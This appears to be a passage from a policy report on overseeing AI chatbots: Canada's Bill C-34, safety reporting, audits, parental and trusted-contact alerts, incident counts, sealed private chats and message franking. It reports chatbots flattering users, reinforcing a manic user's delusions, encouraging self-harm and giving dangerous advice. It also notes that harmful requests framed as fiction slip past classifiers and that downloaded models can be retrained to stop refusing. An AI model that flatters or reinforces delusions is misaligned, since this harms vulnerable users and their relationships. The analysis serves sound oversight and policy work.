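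A crisis intervention protocol could require the assistant to offer a helpline number, or require staff to review the chat or make a referral. It wouldn't necessarily require anyone to call the police. What C-34 would require for a violent user depends on the final wording and on how a regulator applies it. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, similarly said that the effectiveness of the whole bill depends on how the details are worked out.

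The bill would do less about the everyday flattery that can feed a user's delusion. In *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, Ridder (2026) reports that the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown thinks Ottawa will have to go further on sycophancy. A crisis protocol starts only when a person or system recognises a crisis, and a man whose chatbot has told him for weeks that his secret discovery is brilliant may never say anything that looks like one.

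Bill C-34, better known as the Safe Social Media Act, isn't law yet. On October 19 the government tabled a statement on how the bill affects rights under the Canadian Charter. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search and freedom of expression among the rights engaged. Four days later, the second reading debate was still to come (Griffin, *‘Waiting too long’*, 2026). By early December the minister responsible, Marc Miller, had defended the bill before the House of Commons heritage committee and cited Tumbler Ridge as a reason for it. MediaPolicy.ca expects changes to the bill (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

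### Publishing how the system performs

British Columbia's attorney general says in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) that the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits have forced the disclosure of chats that OpenAI had refused to share with the provincial government. But lawsuits expose only the conversations that end in disaster. Nobody sues when a reviewer correctly recognizes a short story as fiction, so court cases can't show how often reviewers are right.

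OpenAI has promised to publish more safety information in a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with an edition covering July to December 2026. Rijo reports that it will explain how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and similar problems, and will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data". OpenAI has said that it will share "meaningful findings", which it will select itself. It hasn't committed to including referrals by country, the number of banned accounts or the error rate of the system that estimates users' ages.

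There is reason to doubt that voluntary reports will be enough. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature by its technology commission, concluded that social media companies' voluntary commitments had largely failed to address harms and that a lack of public data had delayed intervention. It found the same shortage of information about commercial chatbots, which lack independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting, and recommended legislation to require transparency.

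By the end of July 2026, sixteen American states had passed chatbot laws, mostly aimed at emotional harms such as dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, appears to include a modest duty to publish. From July 2027, operators would have to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they had referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have for handling suicidal thoughts.

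A count of crisis referrals is hard to interpret on its own. It could rise because more users are in despair, because the assistant has become better at detecting despair, or because it now gives a helpline number to everyone who mentions a bad day. The count also omits users the assistant should have referred but didn't. A useful safety report needs at least six kinds of figures.

| Figure | What readers could learn from it |
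|---|---|
| Users and conversations screened | Whether a rise in other figures only reflects growth |
| Flags, by type of harm | How much the software picks out, and what it looks for |
| Human reviews, with waiting times | Whether staff keep up with the flags |
| Referrals, by country and type of threat | Where private conversations go, and why |
| Outcomes of referrals | How many led to help, to charges or to nothing |
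| Error rates | How many harmless people the company reports, and how many dangerous ones it misses |

OpenAI has so far published one of these figures for violence, the total number of referrals in one quarter. Suppose that total rose from 200 to 250 while the number of users grew from 900 million to 1.2 billion. A newspaper could report that referrals were up by 25%, although the rate per user had fallen by about 6%. Without figures on outcomes, readers also couldn't tell whether the extra 50 referrals involved would-be attackers or people writing fiction.

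The company would depend on the police to report the outcomes. A law could require the police to send back a short answer after a few months, such as "no concern", "offered help" or "charged". These answers would still be a rough measure, because a man whom an officer talks out of an attack may end up in the same category as a man who never meant to attack anybody.

Some of these figures could expose people. If a report lists one referral in a small country during a month when newspapers there covered one arrest, readers will know whose chats the company passed on. Grouping small countries together would prevent most such disclosures with little downside.

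Publishing a safety figure can also distort it. A company that expects bad headlines about a large number of flags can raise its threshold and flag fewer people. The published number would then improve while the service became more dangerous, unless the report also included an error rate that the company couldn't adjust so easily.

### Independent audits and access for researchers

An outside auditor could start by checking whether the provider counted correctly and followed its own escalation policy. This is ordinary auditing work, and much of it needs only the logs. NYU's requirement to disclose a policy would give the auditor something to compare them with.

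Finding out how many dangerous users the provider missed takes more work. Suppose reviewers dismissed a million flags last year, and an auditor reads a random sample of 3,000 and finds none that they should have escalated. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the true rate of mistakes could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 wrongly dismissed flags in the million. The auditor would learn more per chat by reading the cases that reviewers found hardest, where mistakes are most likely, than by sampling all cases equally.

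Random sampling reveals very little about users whom the software never flagged. If the auditor read the chats of 3,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users and found nothing alarming, as many as 900,000 dangerous users could remain undetected, and those 3,000 people would have lost some privacy.

A better way to test for missed cases is for an auditor, with the provider's agreement, to open test accounts, write conversations that experts agree should lead to a referral, and count how many reach the investigators. If 80 of 100 did, the system's true detection rate for conversations of that kind would probably lie between about 72% and 88%. The auditor could also plant harmless thrillers to measure false alarms. The test uses no real user's words, but the provider would have to stop the process before anyone called the police. The main weakness is that invented attackers may be easier to catch than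 real ones, who often hide what they mean.

Researchers need a different kind of access, because they may ask questions that neither the provider nor an auditor has thought of. Anthropic has let three outside groups study aggregated data about Claude's users, but it chose the groups and can decline to do so again. If researchers had a legal right of access, an independent body could choose them, and a company couldn't exclude a team for publishing embarrassing findings. The researchers would need strict rules about what they could read and keep, because users never agreed to confide in them.

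An auditor that depends on OpenAI for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and charge the provider for the work. In Canada, the Digital Safety Commission that Bill C-34 would create might be well suited to this if Parliament gives it the power and the staff.

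## Reports from users, families and trusted contacts

An auditor can check how a provider handles conversations in general, but the user, or someone who lives with the user, may know about a particular conversation that went wrong. If someone threatens a referee on a football forum, she or any other reader can report it. In a private chat with an AI assistant, the user is the only human witness, and may be planning the harm or suffering it without recognising it.

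### Four users who could report

Suppose an assistant tells a man to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller. If a pharmacist later corrects him, he may well report the mistake, since he knows about it and has nothing to hide. But if he only feels ill and blames something he ate, he won't know there is anything to report.

Users who are developing a delusion are less likely to report the harm, because they believe the delusion. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis, then asked it for advice about himself. Over eight weeks he became severely manic and convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement. He thought he had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American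 tariffs, and ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He contacted several politicians, but only to share his ideas. He later entered a psychiatric ward, and seven months after his discharge he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

One case can't show that ChatGPT caused the mania, which often first appears at about that age and can itself keep someone typing all night. Whatever the cause, the people around him were better placed than he was to see that something was wrong, but they may not have known what to look for. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of such cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis. Someone in a first episode usually has no diagnosis to alert relatives.

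A football fan who asks an assistant for a referee's address is unlikely to report the conversation himself, though he might complain if the assistant refuses to help. The referee has the strongest reason to report it but doesn't know it happened. If the fan shows the chat to his brother, the brother could report it, and it would be better for him to call the police than the provider.

If an assistant assures a woman that she was right to stop speaking to her flatmate, any feedback she sends the company will probably be praise. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering replies higher than critical ones. The flatmate never sees the chat, so cannot report it.

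### Ratings, appeals and alerts

A thumbs-down tells the provider that a user disliked a reply, which is useful when the user has noticed a mistake. It can work even where the provider can't normally read chats, if the user can prove what the assistant wrote. But a rating only records an opinion of the reply, so users shouldn't expect it to bring them help. Ratings from flattered users may also train the model to flatter more. A company could reduce this problem by asking again later, since a user who first felt vindicated may feel differently after losing a friend.

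Appeals correct a different kind of mistake, in which a company bans a user who did nothing wrong. If OpenAI bans a novelist over a violent story, the novelist knows about the ban and has a reason to object. OpenAI says it reviews such appeals.

Two newer channels tell somebody outside the company. OpenAI describes them in *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* and *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

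| Channel | Who learns of the problem | What they see | Whose consent it needs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a reply | OpenAI | The rating, and possibly the whole conversation | The user's, by clicking | Available |
| Appealing a ban | OpenAI | The user's objection and the case against the account | The user's, by appealing | Available |
| Parental alert | One linked parent or guardian | The type of concern, but no transcript | Both must accept the link, and either can end it | Since September 2025 |
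| Trusted contact | One adult the user has chosen | That suicide came up in a worrying way, but no transcript | Both must agree, and either can withdraw | Rollout began in May 2026 |

### What parents hear

Once a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts, OpenAI may alert the parent if trained reviewers find a serious concern about self-harm or signs of disordered eating that could endanger the teenager's health. Since July 2026, it may also alert the parent when it deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violence, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. The parent can't read the chats. A teenager can break the link at any time, but OpenAI then tells the parent.

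Many teenagers aren't covered by the system. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* points out that parents who haven't linked accounts get no alerts. Other teenagers may register as adults. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested adult-registered accounts over many days, and none switched to the teenage version, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

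The same testers wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived. They received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations behind them. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports a total of two alerts for 450 prompts. These totals don't show that the system misses more than 99% of emergencies, because many prompts can come from one account and a parent needs only one alert about them.

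OpenAI disputes the result. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the company said alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that most of the testing may have been over by then. Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alerts.

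The test is more damaging the more accounts "some" refers to. A poor system that alerts parents in only one such case out of five would have only about a 5% chance of sending no alerts for 13 active accounts. With three accounts, it would send none about half the time, so the test would be weak evidence about whether a better system was in place.

The testers suspect that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what the teenager writes. Waiting for a pattern would spare parents some false alarms over song lyrics and dares, but it would miss a teenager who opens a new account during a crisis.

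Parents may also assume that their child is safe because they have received no alerts. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) found that alerts covered only some kinds of harm and warned that families could feel too secure about the rest, such as fraud, hate and violations of privacy. It recommends covering more kinds of harm and sending parents a short summary whenever their child sees a safety warning.

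In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), parents asked for alerts about sex, drugs, bullying and troubling role-play as well as crises, and some wanted to set the threshold themselves. Experts in the same study feared that constant oversight would destroy the openness that makes an AI companion useful, and one would involve parents only as a last resort. A researcher quoted by Northeastern University also doubts that any teenager would willingly use a chatbot that might report to a parent.

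The experts have the better argument about which topics should trigger alerts to parents. A teenager who doesn't want her father alerted when she asks about sex can switch to a rival chatbot in a minute, and then he won't be alerted if she talks about self-harm either. OpenAI's short list of dangers seems about right, so making sure alerts about them arrive reliably is more urgent than changing the list.

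### A contact the user has chosen

Adults had no equivalent until OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced one on May 7. Suppose a woman names her sister as her trusted contact, and the sister accepts within the one-week limit. If the woman later writes about suicide and OpenAI's software flags the chat as serious, ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her sister and suggests ways to start that conversation herself. Trained staff then review the chat, which OpenAI tries to do in under an hour. If they also consider the risk serious, the sister gets a brief message asking her to check in.

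This arrangement deals with much of the conflict between privacy and protection. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) notes that people expect privacy when they disclose suicidal thoughts, that preventing suicide often requires sharing information, and that current systems lack ways to obtain consent for sharing sensitive health data. Here the woman has agreed in advance that one person she chose can be alerted. Unlike a reviewer, the sister can also ring her, go round, and judge from years of knowing her how serious it is. A mistaken alert usually leads only to an awkward phone call.

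The trusted-contact feature covers only suicide. If the woman who has stopped taking her pills never mentions killing herself, her sister won't be alerted. The family of Østergaard's patient wouldn't have been alerted to his resistance movement either. People who have no one to name as a contact can't use the feature, and they may be among those who confide in chatbots most.

OpenAI's promise of a quick review may also depend on few people adding a trusted contact. If 1% of the roughly 1.35 million users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week had one, and each review took ten minutes, the company would need around 56 full-time reviewers for this feature alone. OpenAI describes its review team as small, though it may flag only the most serious of these conversations.

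A broader version could let users choose their own warning signs. Someone who has been manic before might ask ChatGPT to tell his brother if he stops sleeping and starts writing about secret missions. That could prevent a relapse, but it would do little for people in a first episode, who would have had no reason to set it up.

### When the contact is the danger

Alerts rely on the recipient wanting to help. Per Capita's *AI’s Next Safety Test* argues that recent safety improvements focus on distress within the user and do little for people endangered by those around them, including people living with domestic violence or a controlling partner.

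Suppose a husband who already checks his wife's phone insists that she name him as her trusted contact. She ticks the consent box, and OpenAI can't tell that he pressured her. She later tells ChatGPT that she is afraid of him and sometimes wishes she were dead. The alert he receives doesn't quote her, but he now knows that she has been confiding in ChatGPT, and he can demand to see the chat. He might also keep the alert to use against her in a custody dispute.

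Removing an abusive trusted contact also carries a risk, because the contact gets a brief notification, according to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*. A teenager whose account is linked to an abusive father's has the same problem, since OpenAI tells him if she unlinks it. She can link to only one parent at a time, so while she is linked to him, any alert about her goes to him and not to her mother.

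The reviewers who approve self-harm alerts have read the conversation, so they could withhold an alert when the user has described the contact as the threat. OpenAI's help pages on the two features mention no such exception. It would be sensible to add one and to give the user the number of a domestic abuse helpline. OpenAI could also let adults remove a contact without notifying that person. A sister who had been removed might then wrongly assume that she would still hear of a crisis, but that seems less dangerous than provoking a violent husband.

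### How private harm becomes public

Some users recognise the harm only when they read about someone else's. NPR (2026) reported that one man, James, believed he was communicating with a "digital god". James got in touch after a newspaper article mentioned a support group that another user, Brooks, had helped to found. Both now moderate the group. WAER (2026) reported in January that the group, the Human Line, had around 200 members. Some are recovering from delusions, while others are friends and relatives. The worst of their stories involve involuntary hospital stays, disappearances and deaths.

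The Human Line Project, a Canadian advocacy organisation founded by Etienne Brisson, manages the group. Its moderators and members say they have helped several people who were close to a breakdown avoid one, according to Futurism's *Reality Check*. There is no comparison group to test this, but it is plausible, because a member who once believed that his own chatbot was a god can tell a newcomer what to expect from the next conversation with theirs. The group works rather like a forum audience, but only after a user or a worried relative has found it.

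Such groups also help researchers obtain conversations that otherwise only providers could read. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* describes how the Human Line Project helped Stanford researchers study transcripts from 19 people. The chatbots encouraged users' grandiose views of themselves and wrote to them in intimate language, and the conversations included mistaken ideas about AI sentience. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs.

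A transcript is much better evidence than a memory of the conversation, because it includes what the assistant said. But people who share their chats have usually recognised that something went wrong, so the transcripts can't show how often it does. Journalism such as CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, in which users describe their delusions, has the same limitation, because editors have little reason to run stories about chatbots that gave sensible advice.

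### Half a million posts on Reddit

Researchers can find less dramatic complaints by searching what people post without being asked. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, October 2026) analysed 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A Gemini model picked out 575,000 posts about harm from AI and sorted them into 12 categories and 47 narrower ones, which the researchers built from the posts instead of from experts' lists.

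The method found complaints that the experts' lists tend to miss or treat too broadly. Some increased over the 18 months, including complaints that AI agents had breached privacy and security and that employers had adopted AI too early. Others came from people grieving after a company discontinued an AI companion. These are relevant to flattery, because people who would never complain about an affectionate chatbot may complain bitterly when it disappears. A company that counted only complaints might therefore conclude that it should have left the chatbot unchanged.

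The filter makes a fair number of mistakes. Rowe and colleagues checked 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. About 30% of the accepted posts weren't about AI harm, so perhaps 400,000 of the 575,000 accepted posts really were, although a later step removes some of the errors. The researchers also report that the filter found 97% of the relevant posts in this sample. That figure is probably too high for the whole collection, where the filter rejected about nine posts for every one it accepted. The published results imply that one of the 50 rejected posts was relevant. At that rate, the filter missed around 100,000 relevant posts and found closer to 80% of the total. This estimate is unreliable because it depends on a single post, but the 97% figure clearly errs on the high side.

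The finding that a tenth of the posts described harm also does not mean that a tenth of AI users suffer it. Rowe and colleagues chose the communities where such posts were most common, and they counted serious anxiety about AI as well as harm that had already happened. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The researchers present the posts as early warnings, and the biases matter less for that purpose because a new kind of complaint is worth examining even if nobody knows how many people share it.

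### Counting self-harm cases

Incident databases are meant to provide a more orderly record. The AI Incident Database has more than 1,600 reports from news, industry and academic sources, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has gathered over 17,000 incidents from the news. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used both to study the number of conversations each year in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when someone in the United States turned to it about either.

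| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Harm count that a language model drew from those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Distinct individual cases left in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations on these subjects | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |

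The jump in the second row comes almost entirely from two composite stories, which describe many people at once. One was OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. In the OECD monitor, the researchers removed composites and duplicates by hand, which reduced 77 entries for 2025 to three cases with four people harmed. The raw number of entries rose nearly tenfold in a year, but much of that rise came from newspapers writing about the same few deaths.

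Even an accurate count of deaths wouldn't show whether chatbots were becoming more dangerous, because far more people were using them. To estimate a rate, Mengesha and colleagues combined user numbers, OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and OpenAI's test results on how often its models responded badly. By this estimate, the number of bad conversations rose by two thirds, while their share fell from 60% to about 33%. They classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that the harm per conversation is falling while more people are exposed. Their model assigns only 59% weight to that classification, 10% to things getting worse, and the rest to the data being inconclusive.

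The estimate of four million is probably too high, because OpenAI's test used deliberately difficult conversations and models presumably do better on ordinary ones. A bad response also does not necessarily injure anyone. The trend is more reliable than the total, since an exaggeration that is the same in both years cancels out. But the trend still depends on one company's figures and on the assumption that its rivals' chatbots behave like its own.

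None of the numbers behind that rate came from people reporting harm. Reports over-represent harms that are sudden, visible and easy to blame on a chatbot. Suppose that in one year ten users attack someone with an assistant's help, and 100,000 lose a friend because an assistant kept telling them they were right. If journalists uncover nine of the attacks and two of the lost friendships, a database of their reports will show more attacks than lost friendships, even though lost friendships were 10,000 times as common.

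Mandatory reporting won't correct this soon. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act defines serious incidents narrowly and doesn't require authorities to publish the reports, while California's law covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over AI. They recommend surveys and data from providers for harms this private.

Hospitals could also help. The count Dolan describes came from a single medical centre, and it could include patients who had never blamed a chatbot or spoken to a journalist, as long as someone asked about their chatbot use or recorded it. A hospital also knows how many other patients it treated, so it can calculate a rate. It can't count people like the flattered woman and her flatmate, who never see a doctor about their quarrel.

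## Conversations the provider cannot read

Human review, referrals and most monitoring work only if the provider can read the conversation. A few companies now offer assistants whose chats they are technically unable to read. If the woman who has stopped taking her pills confides in one of these assistants, or the football fan uses one to look for the referee's house, no reviewer or investigator will see the conversation.

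### Three ways to shut the provider out

The simplest design runs the model on the user's own phone or computer. The text never leaves the device, so the provider has nothing to read, leak or hand over. But a phone has room only for a fairly small model, so Apple uses one for light tasks and sends heavier requests to its servers. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, an article by Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes AI as less concerning when it runs entirely on the device.

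*Confidential computing* allows a larger model. The model runs in a sealed part of the company's server, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, where the hardware is meant to stop even the server's operator from inspecting the data. According to *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025), other techniques for hiding messages from a server either make the answers worse or are several orders of magnitude slower.

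Apple announced its version, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. Meta's version is Private Processing. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a Meta white paper last updated in October 2026, explains how it works. The message about the pills would go through five steps.

1. The woman's phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it is running the real WhatsApp without identifying her.
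2. The phone connects through a relay that belongs to another company. The relay knows her internet address but can't read the message, while Meta receives the encrypted message without her address.
3. The enclave's hardware sends a signed measurement of the code it is running. The phone compares this with a public log kept by a third company, and sends nothing unless they match. This check is called attestation.
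4. The phone encrypts the message with a temporary key that only it and the enclave hold.
5. The enclave decrypts the message, the model writes a reply, and the enclave encrypts the reply and sends it back. It keeps no access to the conversation once the session is over.

The third design, encrypted storage, protects chats after they end. The user's device holds the key, so the provider stores text it can't read. On its own, this is much weaker, because an ordinary server still has to process each message unencrypted to answer it, and the provider can read it then.

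Confer, a private assistant from Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the encrypted messaging app Signal, uses a sealed server. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, it encrypts conversations with a key that the user's device generates and stores, and people with the technical skill can check the code it runs.

### How well the seal holds

An enclave can have flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in Meta's system, including eight that might have let an attacker bypass its privacy protections. Meta fixed those eight before launch, according to Christakis and Swire's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026). A second auditor, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on the part that summarises messages. It confirmed that the system kept no data, but noted that users are anonymous only as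 long as Meta and the relay company don't combine their information.

Meta also acknowledges in its white paper that the memory on its Nvidia chips isn't encrypted, and neither are the links between chips when a model needs several. To protect the links, Meta relies partly on their speed and on nobody yet selling equipment to tap them. Because the servers are in Meta's own data centres, users still have to trust the company not to attack them.

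A sealed server is more private than a provider's promise not to look, but less private than a model on the user's phone. It should be more than enough to stop a curious employee, but someone who fears a government with skilled engineers and power over Meta has reason to want more protection.

### What users can get in 2026

Meta announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app on May 13, 2026, to roll out over the following months. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) promises that nobody else can read these conversations, which disappear by default. The chats are text only, and users must confirm their age because Meta doesn't allow children under 13. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that the assistant will steer users towards helpful information if it can, then refuse to answer, and eventually stop interacting with them, according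 to Good Morning America.

In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people should have a fully private mode for personal agents. But in late September, Fried (2026) reported in *Meta's new motto* that such a mode for Muse, the company's new assistant, was still only "soon-to-be-available". By default, Meta could use people's interactions with Muse for training.

Marlinspike announced in March that he would work to build Confer's privacy technology into Meta AI while keeping Confer independent. Muffett predicted a "safety regulatory meltdown" (*Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*). Confer was still running in November, and Marlinspike said he couldn't read its users' chats (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*).

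### Which safeguards survive

The table shows what each design permits. Whether a company builds a given safeguard is a separate matter.

| Safeguard | Model on the user's device | Sealed server | Ordinary server with encrypted history |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-model judgment | Yes, unless the user removes it | Yes | Yes |
| Automated scanning | On the device only | Inside the enclave only | Yes, as messages arrive |
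| Aggregate statistics | If the app sends counts | If the enclave releases counts | Yes, for new messages |
| Human review | If the user shares the chat | If the user shares the chat | As messages arrive, or later if the user shares the chat |
| User reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model can still use its own judgment when the provider cannot read the conversation, but that judgment may be worse in a model small enough to run on a phone. In the two-sided test of flattery, the small model Llama-8B found both people in a quarrel blameless far more often than Claude or Gemini did. A skilled user can also retrain a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses anything. When a developer fixes a dangerous mistake, copies already downloaded keep making it until their owners update them.

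Automated scanning in a sealed server can change the reply but can't alert anyone. Christakis and Swire explain that Meta runs classifiers inside the enclave alongside the assistant. If the football fan's question crosses a threshold, a classifier can trigger a refusal even if the model would have answered, and Meta never learns of the refusal. The white paper describes hiding even the amount of data sent to and from the classifiers, since an observer might use it to guess their results. Christakis and Swire expect these classifiers to miss the same things as in ordinary chats, such as harmful requests disguised as fiction or built up over many messages.

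The lack of memory makes some of those harder to catch. Incognito Chat loses the context when the user leaves, so if the fan rants about the referee on Monday and asks about home security on Thursday, the assistant won't connect the two. Forgetting may help a man with a growing delusion a little, because the assistant has no record of having praised his secret discovery for weeks, though he can paste in an earlier chat.

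A provider can still collect statistics. Meta (2026) describes Scam Alert, an optional WhatsApp feature, then in limited testing, that looks for scams in messages from people outside the user's contacts. A model on the phone scans the messages and warns only the user, who can block the sender, report the message or mark the chat as trusted. Meta receives approximate counts of warnings and of users' responses, with differential privacy to hide any one person's contribution. The same method could show how often an assistant's self-harm classifier was triggered and whether that changed after an update, but Meta couldn't read a sample of the chats to find out why.

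Human review is the hardest safeguard to keep. With a sealed server, reviewers cannot read the text, and the anonymous credential and the relay also hide who wrote it. Even if the enclave could detect a murder plan, there would be no name to give the police. To report one, Meta would have to build both a way to release the text from the enclave and a way to identify the user.

An alert to a trusted contact could still work, because the user's phone stores the contact's details. Suppose a million people let their phones scan their chats and message a person of their choice if they seem suicidal. If 0.15% of them show explicit signs in a given week, and a classifier catches 80% of these people and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest, the phones would send about 1,200 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones that week. On average, each user would cause a false alarm about once every 19 years. That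 seems tolerable when a mistake leads to an awkward phone call from a sister, even though nobody reviews the alert first. The same classifier would be useless for alerting the police to would-be murderers, who are far rarer.

### Message franking

A user can always show a sealed chat to the provider, but the provider then needs to know whether it is genuine. Encrypted messaging apps have the same problem. If the football fan sends his threat to the referee through one, she can report it with a screenshot, but anyone can fake a screenshot, so the company can't tell whether he wrote the threat or she invented it.

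Facebook introduced *message franking* for encrypted chats on Messenger in 2016. It relies on a cryptographic *commitment*, a short code that fixes a message's content without revealing it. Message franking uses HMAC, a standard function that computes such a code from a secret key and a text.

1. The fan's phone picks a random key *r* and computes a commitment to his message *m*, C = HMAC(*r*, *m*). Nobody can work out the message from C alone, and nobody can feasibly find a different message and key that produce the same C.
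2. The phone encrypts *m* and *r* together and sends them to the company with C attached.
3. The company can't read the message, but it uses its own secret key *k* to stamp the commitment, T = HMAC(*k*, C, sender, recipient, time). It then passes everything on to the referee.
4. Her phone decrypts *m* and *r* and recomputes C. If the result doesn't match, the phone rejects the message, so the fan can't avoid a later report by attaching a false commitment.
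5. If she reports the threat, her phone sends the company *m*, *r*, C, T and the details of who sent it and when. The company recomputes both codes. If they match, the fan sent her exactly those words at that time.

The company learns only what this one message says, not the rest of the conversation. The method works only if the commitment matches a single message. In 2018 Yevgeniy Dodis and three other cryptographers showed that Facebook's version for attachments did not guarantee this. A sender could build one encrypted file that opened as an abusive picture with one key and a harmless picture with another, so that the abusive picture never appeared in the report.

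### Franking a model's replies

A report about an AI assistant may accuse the provider's own product. Facebook's stamp would then be of little use, because only the company that holds *k* can check it. It would be better for the enclave to sign each reply digitally, so that anyone could check it with a public key. If an assistant told a man to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller, he could prove to a regulator or a court that it had, even if the provider denied it.

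The signature would also need to cover the messages before the reply. Otherwise a user could report advice about a painkiller and leave out his request for a scene in which a bad doctor poisons a patient. The enclave could compute each new commitment from the latest message and the previous commitment, which would link the commitments in a chain. The user could still share only part of the chat, but he couldn't present it as the whole chat.

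Signed replies create a risk for the user. People can deny that a screenshot of an ordinary chat is real, but they couldn't deny a signed transcript, so it would be useful to a thief or a controlling husband who got hold of the phone. But if chats disappear by default, someone who learns a month later that the advice was dangerous has nothing to report. An option to save a signed copy would let users decide which risk worries them more.

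Signatures would prove less for a model on the user's own device, because the user could alter the model before it signed anything. The provider could instead run the reported prompts through an unaltered copy and check whether it gave similar replies. Since models usually choose their words partly at random, the provider might have to run each prompt many times.

The bigger limitation is that the referee isn't in the conversation. On Messenger she receives the threat and can report it, but when the fan asks an assistant for her address, only the model receives the request. A provider could program the enclave to report in her place by releasing a chat when a classifier finds a credible plan to kill someone. Outsiders can check the enclave's code, so the rule could be public, which would be better than an unpublished threshold. But the classifier would flag some harmless chats and miss some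 real plans, as classifiers for rare dangers usually do, and governments might press the company to add political offences to the list. The provider would also be able to read any chat the enclave released.

### The case for sealed chats and the case against

Marlinspike thinks the usual approach to AI safety is building the largest and most efficient mass surveillance system in history. Constantin reports that Marlinspike objects to companies scoring everything users do for "badness" and sending the worst of it to human reviewers. He would monitor the models instead of users, training narrow models to each recognise one kind of bad behaviour and using them to check the general ones.

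This approach suits harms that come from the assistant, such as flattery or bad medical advice. Testers can also talk to a sealed assistant and judge its replies without reading anybody's chats. The approach does less about a user who is dangerous whatever the assistant does. For example, a well-behaved model would refuse to help the football fan, but nobody would warn the referee.

Sealed chats also protect people from readers other than safety reviewers. Project Lily's contractors read intimate conversations to judge the chatbot's style, and a hacker who breaks into a provider's storage could read them too. Neither could read chats that the company itself can't open. Christakis and Swire point out that a court can't order a company to produce chats it doesn't have. A government that wants a list of everyone who has asked about abortion or protest can't get it from Meta's sealed server.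 People who believe their chats are sealed may also speak more freely, as participants did when they thought a virtual interviewer was fully automated.

A provider that cannot read conversations cannot review them or make referrals. If the Tumbler Ridge attacker had used such a provider's assistant, no reviewer would have seen her account in June 2025, and there would have been no logs for a judge to release in December 2026. A family whose son died after months of conversation with the assistant might never learn what it told him.

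Christakis and Swire argue that the police still have plenty of other evidence, including location records, data about who contacts whom, and cloud backups. That is a good answer when the police already have a suspect, but a weaker one when the chat is the first sign that somebody is dangerous, because nobody yet has a reason to look up that person's location.

The loss could also be larger than the number of sealed-chat users suggests, because people with something to hide have more reason to choose sealed chats. In the example of a billion users, two independent checks left 810 dangerous people and 1,000 harmless ones on the list. Suppose half of the dangerous users and 5% of the harmless ones switch to sealed chats. The list would then contain 405 dangerous people and 950 harmless ones, so the dangerous share would fall from 45% to 30%. Banning sealed servers would prevent only some of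 this, because someone determined to plan something harmful can already download a model and run it at home.

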